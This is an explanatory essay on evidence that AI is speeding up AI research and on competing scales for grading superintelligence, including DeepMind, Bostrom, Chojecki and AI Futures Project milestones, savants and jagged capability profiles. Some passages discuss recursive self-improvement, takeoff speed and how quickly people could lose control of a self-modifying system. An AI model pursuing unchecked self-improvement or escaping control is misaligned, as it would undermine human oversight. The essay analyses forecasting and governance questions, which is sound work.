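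The evaluators' main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The evaluators guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

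Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help competitors.

The true figure may also be lower, since the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

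Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had raised a similar doubt in the spring about Claude Mythos, the model that first seemed to break the trend. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post in Gary Marcus's newsletter, cites his graph, which put Mythos close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's own index. The graph converted Anthropic's internal scores to the public scale, so the disagreement was mostly about which earlier models to compare Mythos with. A single jump could also come from a model being unusually large rather than from AI doing research.

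Later data weaken this criticism. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone who looks only at public models can still see one jump in otherwise steady progress. The whole line is steeper when Anthropic's newer internal models are included.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of that report, the company said the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low.

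If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better software, so to double the total, software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity is 1, the labour needed rises with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times.

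Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit, but employees' impressions are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that it revealed little about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

A tenfold speed-up is also surprisingly large given OpenAI's figures. By Amdahl's law, such a speed-up requires that at most a tenth of researchers' former work still proceeds at human speed. OpenAI's agents fail at about half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Anthropic may be further ahead, and an agent can save a lot of time even if it needs help. Still, the comparison suggests either that the doubling is somewhat too high or that researchers need less extra labour than Cotra's model implies.

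### From faster research to superintelligence

AI is speeding up AI research. The size of the speedup is uncertain, but OpenAI's records, the expert comparison in TasteVal and METR's inspection all indicate one, using different kinds of data. This does not mean that the process will end in superintelligence.

If progress stays at twice its old pace, what would have taken ten years takes five. That would be an important speedup of the route through better methods, but not an explosion. Now suppose instead that the pace doubles again with every further "old year" of progress, meaning the amount once made in a year. The next old year takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and an unlimited number of them fit into a single year. Cotra similarly gets superintelligence less than a year away when she naively extrapolates a compounding acceleration.

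METR's measurement cannot distinguish these two futures, because both could include a single year at double speed. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that their single-chip results also hold for the largest training runs.

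A self-improvement loop could also accelerate for a while and then slow down. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, but only about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress would matter a great deal if AI were already close to superintelligence, but otherwise might not be enough to reach it.

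To reach superintelligence, self-improvement would also have to make AI superior to humans in virtually all domains, including ones such as diplomacy where feedback is slow and ambiguous. AI companies can measure within hours whether a change to a training method works, so a self-improvement loop would favour abilities that can be tested quickly and reliably. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Better learning algorithms might also help where feedback is slow, since an algorithm that learns from fewer examples is useful wherever examples are scarce. Chalmers's argument depends on such a link between the self-improving ability and all the others, but there is little evidence about how strong it is.

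Conversely, AI could become superintelligent without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues against the idea that machines will rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but neither Bostrom's definition nor DeepMind's requires that much. Even if recalcitrance rose as fast as intelligence, making growth linear, a system would eventually pass any fixed threshold unless it reached a ceiling first. Superintelligence could therefore still arrive even if Thorstad is right about growth rates, but it would come later and with more warning.

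Researchers would need to see the pace of progress keep rising while computing power stayed the same to show that the loop itself was driving it. Nobody has run that experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers had far more computing power in 2026 than the year before, and Anthropic's spending on computing power has also been rising quickly.

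## How has superintelligence been divided into degrees?

If AI passes the human level, it will probably go through several stages before anyone agrees that it is superintelligent. Vinge named two levels above human, weak and strong superhumanity, and Chalmers also named two, AI+ and AI++. Later writers proposed scales with more levels, partly so that forecasters could predict when AI would reach each level and governments could set rules for it. These scales measure different things, so the same system can rank at the top of one and near the bottom of another.

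### Bostrom's four baselines

*Superintelligence 6*, another post from Grace's reading group, explains the four points that Bostrom's 2014 book marks on a curve of rising machine intelligence. The first is the human level. At the second, "crossover", the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself. At the third, the level of civilisation, a single system is as capable as all of humanity. The fourth, strong superintelligence, lies beyond that.

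Crossover differs from the other degrees because it depends on who does the work, not on how clever the system is. The post uses Google as an example. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, making its search engine 10% faster would save them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive hardly any sooner. Google would be much closer to crossover if its products also organised its employees' thoughts, cooked their meals and drove them to work.

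Crossover could also come at a different point from where Bostrom drew it. The post describes a simple model in which a project starts a tenth as large as the rest of the world, and the world helps to improve it. The project reaches crossover only when it is as large as the world, so it reaches crossover and the civilisation level at the same time. A system that was very good at AI research but poor at everything else might reach crossover before it reached the human level in general.

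### A ladder for each domain

A scale first published on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, compares machines with people in one domain at a time. Its examples come from board games.

| Rung | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Weaker than people, but can surprise them | Chess programs against masters, 1986 |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses others | Chess on a home computer against a strong amateur, 1991 |
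| High-human | Plays like an exceptionally good human | Chess, just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess, 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess, about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Wins by a huge margin, or in ways that shock experts | Go, 2017 |
| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Draughts, 2007 |

The degrees do not always come in this order. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is optimal but not superhuman, since people can play perfectly too. A program can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly encircling its stones, a tactic that another program had discovered. The Go program would still have easily beaten any champion who did not know the tactic, but someone who did could have given it useful advice.

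"Efficient" is the most useful of these degrees. It applies the "human obsolescence" test, which Genewein and colleagues rejected, to a single domain, where the test is easier to carry out. It also matters in practice, because nobody can count on a system that is efficient at planning to overlook a strategy that a person can see.

On this ladder, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain. The only exceptions are domains where there is no room to do better than optimal performance, such as noughts and crosses, in which it must be optimal.

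### Levels of AGI

The best-known numbered scale comes from Google DeepMind. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system's performance from 0 (no AI) to 5 and classifies it as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
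| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators of 2022 |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the original scale's examples for the top two levels. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put the leading language models at Level 1 because the models wrote short essays competently but were still weak at most other tasks.

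"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. This makes the levels harder to reach than they appear. The rule for generality makes them easier, because a system needs to reach the threshold only on "most" cognitive tasks. Taken literally, the rule would count a general system as an ASI if it slightly outperformed everyone at 51% of tasks. Bostrom's 2014 definition is far stricter, because it requires a system to "greatly" exceed human cognitive performance in "virtually all" domains of interest.

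The steps between levels are also uneven. If ability in a field follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, the 99th is 2.33, and the best person in a million is about 4.75. In a field of a million people, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is therefore slightly bigger than the distance from Level 2 to Level 4. In a field of a thousand, where the best person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the step is only about a third of that distance.

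In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) kept the performance levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised the choice between "narrow" and "general" as too crude and proposed five levels of generality instead. A system that could do all office work and nothing else, for example, fits neither "narrow" nor "general" well.

DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), keeps the levels but describes each system in more detail. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows what share of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This sample sets a lower standard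 than "skilled adults", because someone at the 99th percentile of the population in reasoning might be an average mathematician.

### The same system under different names

The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects the idea of a "human level", because people differ so much and because AI is bound to be uneven. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The essay's chapter on definitions, Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, sets out four levels of general-purpose AI:

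- Human-competitive AI performs tasks at the average human level.
- Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks at expert level, but with limited autonomy.
- Full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at expert level or beyond.
- Superintelligence far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise.

Aguirre asks readers to picture full AGI as the ten most capable people they know of, combined into one tireless person who speaks 100 languages. A superintelligence would be at least as capable as a large number of such AGIs, well coordinated and running at 100 times human speed.

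Researchers would classify a system differently if it matched but did not surpass the best experts at everything, and worked without supervision. Aguirre would call it full AGI, while Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and ASI. It would be at Level 4 on DeepMind's numbered scale. *How Far Are We From AGI?* (2024) would count it as "Superhuman AGI", a label that requires only that a system can fully replace people in real-world tasks.

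OpenAI's 2024 scale has five tiers, the highest being AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) asked where the scale placed artificial superintelligence, which OpenAI had described as more intelligent than all humans put together. A predicted date for "AGI" or "superintelligence" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the scale.

### A scale with numerical thresholds

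Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace such descriptions with measurements. The scale is modelled on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory, coordination and value for money, and combines the scores with a geometric mean, which a low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give an ordinary average of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72. A zero on any axis makes the combined score zero.

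The scale has six levels of autonomous AI (AAI), from AAI-0 to AAI-5. AAI-0 is a fixed script. An AAI-1 system can plan and use tools but cannot improve itself. An AAI-2 system keeps improving itself in at least one domain for a week. An AAI-3 system, or "baby AGI", does so in several domains and learns to use new kinds of tool without help. An AAI-4 system, or full AGI, matches human professionals in every family of tasks at a competitive cost.

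To reach AAI-5, or superintelligence, a system must beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin, such as two standard errors. It must also keep improving itself without strongly diminishing returns and produce a steady flow of innovations.

The requirement of a significant margin concerns the certainty of a lead more than its size, so an evaluator can make a tiny advantage count as "superhuman" by setting more tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.81 and the experts 0.80, and the difference between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lead is half a standard error with 25 tasks, so the system fails, but two standard errors with 400 tasks, so it passes.

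The axes also stop at 1, and Chojecki suggests the performance of an expert team as one possible ceiling. If an evaluator chooses that ceiling, a system that matches the team gets the same score as one that is ten times better.

Chojecki also proves that, under certain conditions, an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-5 in finite time. One condition is that every axis below its threshold rises by at least a fixed amount for each unit of resources the system spends. Another is that the system's lead over the experts grows in the same way. For example, if planning has to rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and gains at least 0.01 for every million dollars spent, it will reach 0.9 for $20 million or less. The mathematics is simple, but the conditions assume most of what Thorstad and other sceptics dispute, namely that returns will not shrink towards zero.

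Even this scale's labels have changed. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which appeared a month later, uses the same levels but describes AAI-4 as an analogue of "superintelligent" performance.

### From automated coder to ASI

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely abandons the term "AGI" and forecasts five more precise milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
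| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the entire coding staff of a company that is building AGI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Surpass the company's top researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Perform "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" |
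| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first three concern only AI research. In an update three months later, the AI Futures Project described the Automated Coder as the point at which a company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI.

The definitions specify several details that other writers leave open. They limit an Automated Coder to 5% of the company's computing power and a Superhuman AI Researcher to 1%. They also treat each system as if it had been dropped into the present day, so the human standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. Finally, they put a number on "virtually all". Given three months and the resources of a large technology company, a TED-AI could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

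### Twice the gap, on which scale?

In the original wording, an ASI's lead over the best humans is "2x greater" than the best humans' lead over the median professional. "2x greater" could literally mean three times as large, but a formula given for AI researchers shows that it means twice as large.

Suppose the median professional scores 1 on some task and the best human scores 8. On a linear scale the gap is 7 points, so an ASI needs to score 8 + 2 × 7 = 22. On a logarithmic scale the gap is a ratio. The best human scores 8 times as high as the median, so an ASI needs the best human's score multiplied by 8 twice, or 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

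The choice could greatly change a forecast. A system that scored 8 and doubled its score every year would reach 22 in about a year and a half, and 512 in six years.

The AI Futures Project measures ability by its rarity instead of by raw scores or their logarithms. It asks how rare a given ability would be in an endless supply of similar people, as if one could sample from parallel Earths, and converts the answer into standard deviations on a bell curve. This method gives 22 if raw scores in a field follow a bell curve, and 512 if their logarithms do. So the threshold depends on how human ability is distributed, which differs between fields.

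The threshold for ASI also depends on how many people work in the field. If the best human is one in a million, at 4.75 standard deviations above the median, an ASI has to reach about 14.3 standard deviations, a level that only one person in roughly 5 × 10^45 would attain. If the best is one in a thousand, the ASI needs only about 9.3 standard deviations. The AI Futures Project reduces this problem by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the profession. That makes fields more comparable, but nobody has observed the median of such a profession.

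Chess is one of the few fields in which ratings extend well above the human level. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2,500, an ASI needs 2,882 + 2 × 382 = 3,646. The leading programs are rated about that high, though on lists that are only loosely comparable with human ones. If the median is instead 1,800, as it might be if everyone who took the SAT had trained at chess, the threshold rises to 5,046, and programs that no human can beat are not superintelligent at chess. Even perfect play might not reach that rating, because so many games would end in draws.

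Tests with a maximum score cause a similar problem. If the median professional scores 60% and the best human 98%, the linear rule requires a score of 174%. One can instead measure the odds of a correct answer, which are 1.5 to 1 for the median professional and 49 to 1 for the best human, almost 33 times higher. Applying that ratio twice more gives odds of about 52,000 to 1, so the machine could make only one mistake in roughly 52,000 questions.

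Any definition that compares gaps has this weakness, including Chalmers's AI++, which relies on the gap between humans and mice. Chojecki's AAI-5 has it too, because it requires a system to climb two equal steps above AAI-4. A step of size 1 from 0.5 leads to 0.82 on one of the two scales he suggests and to 0.73 on the other.

The rule does handle some simple cases well. All competent adults are equally good at noughts and crosses, so the gap is zero, twice the gap is zero, and a perfect player counts as superintelligent at the game. But the rule sets a low bar for tasks at which people are nearly equal and far from perfect. If the median person can hold four items in mind and the best person six, a machine that can hold ten is superintelligent at that task on a linear scale.

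### Where one system lands

Solo is an imaginary system that far surpasses any single expert in any subject but usually performs worse than a whole research field. It works without supervision, its owners forbid it to modify itself, and it is as far above the best expert as the best expert is above the median professional.

| Scheme | Comparison class | Breadth | Margin at the top level | Testing above the human level | Solo's place |
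|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | One human, then civilisation | General | Unspecified | No test proposed | Above human level, before crossover |
| Arbital ladder | People in that domain | One domain at a time | Huge, unless play is already optimal | Works well in games | Superhuman, not efficient |
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults | Narrow, or most tasks | Any lead over everyone | Needs a benchmark nobody has built | Level 5, ASI |
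| Aguirre | Individual experts, then all expertise combined | All domains | "Far" | No test proposed | Full AGI |
| Chojecki | Teams of experts | Every family of tasks tested | Statistically significant | Numerical, but tried only on synthetic data | AAI-1 |
| AI Futures Project | Median professional and best human | Virtually all tasks | Twice the human gap | Jobs for TED-AI; indirect for ASI | TED-AI, halfway to ASI |
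| Genewein and colleagues | Median human, then huge expert groups | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better, about ten times faster | Nobody can assemble the groups | Between AGI and ASI |

Solo reaches the highest of DeepMind's numbered levels but only the second-lowest of Chojecki's. Its combined score on Chojecki's scale is zero because it never revises itself. Its owners could raise that score by lifting a restriction, without making Solo any better at physics or law. Chojecki's scale is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do today, but it may be a better guide to how quickly people could lose control of it.

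### Are AGI and superintelligence the same thing?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that there are no degrees between AGI and superintelligence. He starts from a strict definition, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.

Humans fail this test. Yampolskiy quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, although the signals would contain the same information. Narrow programs can already do things that no unaided person can, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing. A true AGI would combine the abilities of all narrow programs. It could also think faster than people, work as a group and do what humans cannot, which covers all three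 of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Yampolskiy concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same, and that the debate about how fast AI will pass from one to the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions".

But defining AGI differently doesn't make AI develop faster. If AGI means what others call superintelligence, the stages they place between the two still exist, but below AGI. Getting from human-level AI to Yampolskiy's AGI could take a week or a century, and he gives no reason to expect one over the other.

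Systems that can all learn everything learnable could also differ enormously in speed, with one mastering a language in a second and another in a year. Yampolskiy cannot easily dismiss such differences, because he uses speed himself. To show that humans cannot learn a task, he suggests estimating how long they would need and checking whether that exceeds even a 120-year life.

He has a stronger point about the choice of tasks. People design tests around what people can do, so levels based on such tests could miss a machine's most unusual abilities. DeepMind's top level, Level 5, at least allows for such abilities, since according to Fortune it includes tasks that no human can do.

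### Would the stages pass too quickly to matter?

Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence: slow, over decades or centuries; moderate, over months or years; and fast, over minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Dividing superintelligence into degrees would be of little use if AI could pass through all of them in a few days.

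Part of his case for speed rests on one-off gains, such as absorbing whole libraries or moving to more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have used up such gains before reaching human level. That has largely happened, since companies already train models on much of the public internet and run them in enormous data centres.

The AI Futures Project considers rapid self-improvement plausible, but its forecasts leave time for intermediate stages. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expects a faster transition. They disagree mostly because they make different guesses about how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions. According to an AI Futures Project post, replacing Kokotajlo's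 guess with Lifland's lengthens the transition from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Even one year is enough time to act. METR's inspection of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so evaluators could repeat it four times in a year. If the last stages passed within days, governments would have to base their rules on the early stages, so defining those precisely would be more important.

Forecasts also need precise stages, because a change of definition can move them a lot. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence warns that it can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, but the corresponding milestone in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, from April 2025, was a "superhuman coder". To reach it, an AI company had to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human research engineers,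 with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. That is at least 900 times the engineers' combined output, whereas an Automated Coder only has to replace them.

### Testing beyond the best human

Comparing a system with a sample of people cannot show that it is superintelligent. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. They mention a stricter test, requiring a system to match or beat the sample's highest score on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty in a highest score is hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 people has only about a 0.1% chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million talent. Beating everyone in the sample would show that a system was very good, but not that it was better than every human, let alone by the margin the AI Futures Project requires.

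Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by comparing machines with one another. A chess program can be rated at 3,600 without a human opponent at that level, because it can play other programs whose ratings are known. Similarly, computers can check proofs in mathematics, but many fields have neither clear winners nor reliable checks.

The "efficient" level is easier to test outside games, because evaluators only have to check whether experts' changes improve the system's results. For medical diagnoses, they can use the patients' later condition. For a plan whose effects take twenty years to appear, they would have to rely on other experts' opinions, and those experts might reject the machine's plan because it was better than anything they would have thought of.

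## Can a system be superintelligent in some domains only?

The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any person and can do nothing else. Some writers call such a system a narrow superintelligence. Under Bostrom's 2014 definition the phrase is a contradiction, because a superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually all domains.

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel, uses "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. He rejects the term "narrow superintelligence" because it is wordier and corrupts the older definition. His savants range from programs that predict protein shapes to pocket calculators. In *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Fletcher and Khan add that search engines have been better than any individual at recalling facts for at least a decade, yet nobody calls them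 AGI. Anyone who uses the term "narrow superintelligence" therefore has to apply it to calculators or explain why they don't qualify.

If a company promises "medical superintelligence" within a few years, a listener who knows only Bostrom's definition will expect a far more powerful system than the company means.

Both vocabularies also lack a term for a system that outperforms people in an intermediate number of domains. Sotos illustrates his distinction with a superintelligence that beats people in 17 of 20 domains and a savant that beats them in two. Leading AI models are probably closer to a system that beats people in ten than to either of these.

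### Are savants the greater danger?

Sotos argues that savants deserve more attention than superintelligence. An intelligence with no connection to the outside world cannot harm anyone, so the danger depends on what it can control, such as weapons, laboratories or computer networks. Stalin was not superintelligent, but his control of the Soviet security apparatus let him kill a million people in two years, which he could not have done in Switzerland with the same brain.

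A malicious person can already use savant software, which is superintelligent in only some domains. Together, the person and the software perform at least as well as a human in every domain and far better in the software's specialty. Sotos worries most about biotechnology, where such software could spread knowledge that only a few experts now have. He adds that this software must exist before superintelligence, because a superintelligence must itself excel at biotechnology.

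He supports the argument with a formula. If N people can each end civilisation, and each has the same probability P of doing so in a given year, the median time until someone does is

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

Sotos sets P at one in a million. A superintelligence no more dangerous than one of these people would raise N by one, which would make almost no difference. He also considers a much more dangerous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. The last column below shows the effect of adding it.

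| People able to end civilisation | Median survival without the machine | With a machine at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

With 3,000 people, the machine cuts the median from 231 years to 13, so it matters there. It matters little only in the bottom row, where people are already likely to destroy civilisation within a few years. Sotos took the figure of 180,000 from the number of scientists who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had been as dangerous as he assumed since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. This suggests his figures for human danger are too high, and lower figures would make the machine matter more.

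The formula also treats a superintelligence as one more person acting alone. A real one might invent new weapons or help thousands of people use existing ones. It might also help defenders, though Sotos expects defence to lag because microbes can spread before anyone develops a countermeasure.

His practical advice is more convincing than his title. Securing laboratories and weapons protects against malicious people now and would restrict a superintelligence later, since even a brilliant machine would need time to obtain physical supplies. But the first dangerous software need not be a savant, because a general-purpose model could become good enough at biology to be dangerous while still poor at many other things.

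### Jagged profiles

A system has a jagged capability profile if it is far above people in some domains and below them in others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure jaggedness. People have uneven abilities too, so the method compares a model with the human average on each task, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth.

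The jaggedness index is based on how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task. It is the standard deviation of those results across tasks. The paper illustrates the index with two Google models and two tests: the American mathematics competition AIME and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
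|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more at its weaker one. Two tests are too few to establish a general trend. The human averages also come from different groups, since only strong students qualify for the AIME. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would have a larger lead in mathematics and more jagged profiles.

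The index can show whether a model has lost its human-level weaknesses, but it also can't show how even the model's abilities are once they are well above the human level. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics, so it had almost no room to improve. A flawless system would score +2.50 in mathematics and +1.57 on the puzzles, for an index of 0.47, whatever else it could do. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping each result, for example at 3 standard deviations, to stop extreme values from dominating. With that cap, a system 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another would count as perfectly smooth.

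### Why does training leave gaps?

Developers can train a model most effectively where they have plenty of data and a reliable way to grade answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on problems with checkable answers may raise a model's strongest abilities further above the rest, while more varied initial training data may make its abilities more even. They have not tested this.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans offers a simple model of how gaps in ability arise. The AI system in the model has the right answers at scattered points and estimates everything in between. Its errors are small near those points and largest midway between two that are far apart.

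Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user's questions fall in wide gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest, so a benchmark average can make a system look more reliable than its users find it.

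Missing data does not explain every failure. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes small networks trained on an artificial task: they had to add up records on a board, then combine one of the sums with information from earlier boards to predict the next board. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the study's pass mark, yet they failed on specially constructed sequences. A network could contain the right sum without using it in its prediction, or lose the sum during further training.

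Human data may also leave out part of what people do when they think. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) hypothesizes that the later stages of training restore only some of the mental functions that people rely on in long tasks. One sign of trouble is Ord's finding that AI systems' results on coding tasks fit a roughly constant chance of failure per unit of working time. At a constant rate, a system that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

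### Do the gaps close as systems improve?

Doubling the number of supports under Gans's bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Gans concludes that scaling makes a system more reliable but no less jagged in relative terms.

The system can still overtake people everywhere. A walker who refuses any span longer than 6 metres could not cross the first bridge but could cross all of the second. In Gans's full model, which scatters the known points at random, the share of tasks that fall in gaps longer than a tolerable length L is (1 + λL) × e^(−λL), where λ is the density of known points. If that share starts at 74%, doubling the density cuts it to 41%. Two more doublings cut it to 9% and then 0.3%. The profile would be just as jagged in relative terms, but nearly all of it would be above the standard.

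This assumes that new knowledge is added at random. A company that sells coding tools has good reason to add more programming data, even if its system's widest gaps are in negotiation. Those gaps may remain until someone deliberately fills them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contain. Progress could be quick if the remainder is mostly tasks that nobody has yet tried to train systems for, but learning from a single experience might require a new method.

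Morris and colleagues expect AI abilities to remain uneven across domains, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might find its own weaknesses and train itself to fix them. Most of the evidence for lasting gaps comes from systems that cannot yet do this.

### Limited by design, or only by name?

Some writers want systems that are superhuman but deliberately restricted. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described an early version of this idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He imagined a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design chips, and others would develop new services. People could then have superhuman help in virtually every field without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

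Drexler's model limits the autonomy of each service but not what the services can do together. Its main weakness is commercial, because a customer who has to connect twenty services by hand will pay for an agent that does it, and companies now sell such agents.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposes what he calls humanist superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have restrictions on their autonomy. He expects them to be easier to control than a system built to beat people at everything. In a version of the essay for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence".

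His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most. The doctors in that test could not look anything up, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage. More importantly, the system got its best result by directing o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Only the application was specific to medicine, and o3 could also write software or discuss politics.

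Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, plan and cope with daily life, is hard to call domain-specific. His shorter definition on Microsoft AI's website does not mention domains. It requires only that the AI remain controllable, aligned and in service to humanity. These safety requirements would apply equally to a system with no limits on its ability.

Meta's version concerns who directs the technology. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg contrasts a tool for personal empowerment with a force that replaces large parts of society. PPC Land quotes his aim of letting people direct superintelligence "towards what they value in their own lives". This aim limits neither the system's abilities nor its autonomy. It also may not give people full control, since a company that runs the model can still decide what its users may do with it. Nolan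 (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reports that Meta may keep some models to itself because of the risks.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, introduce the term "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Such a system can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills.

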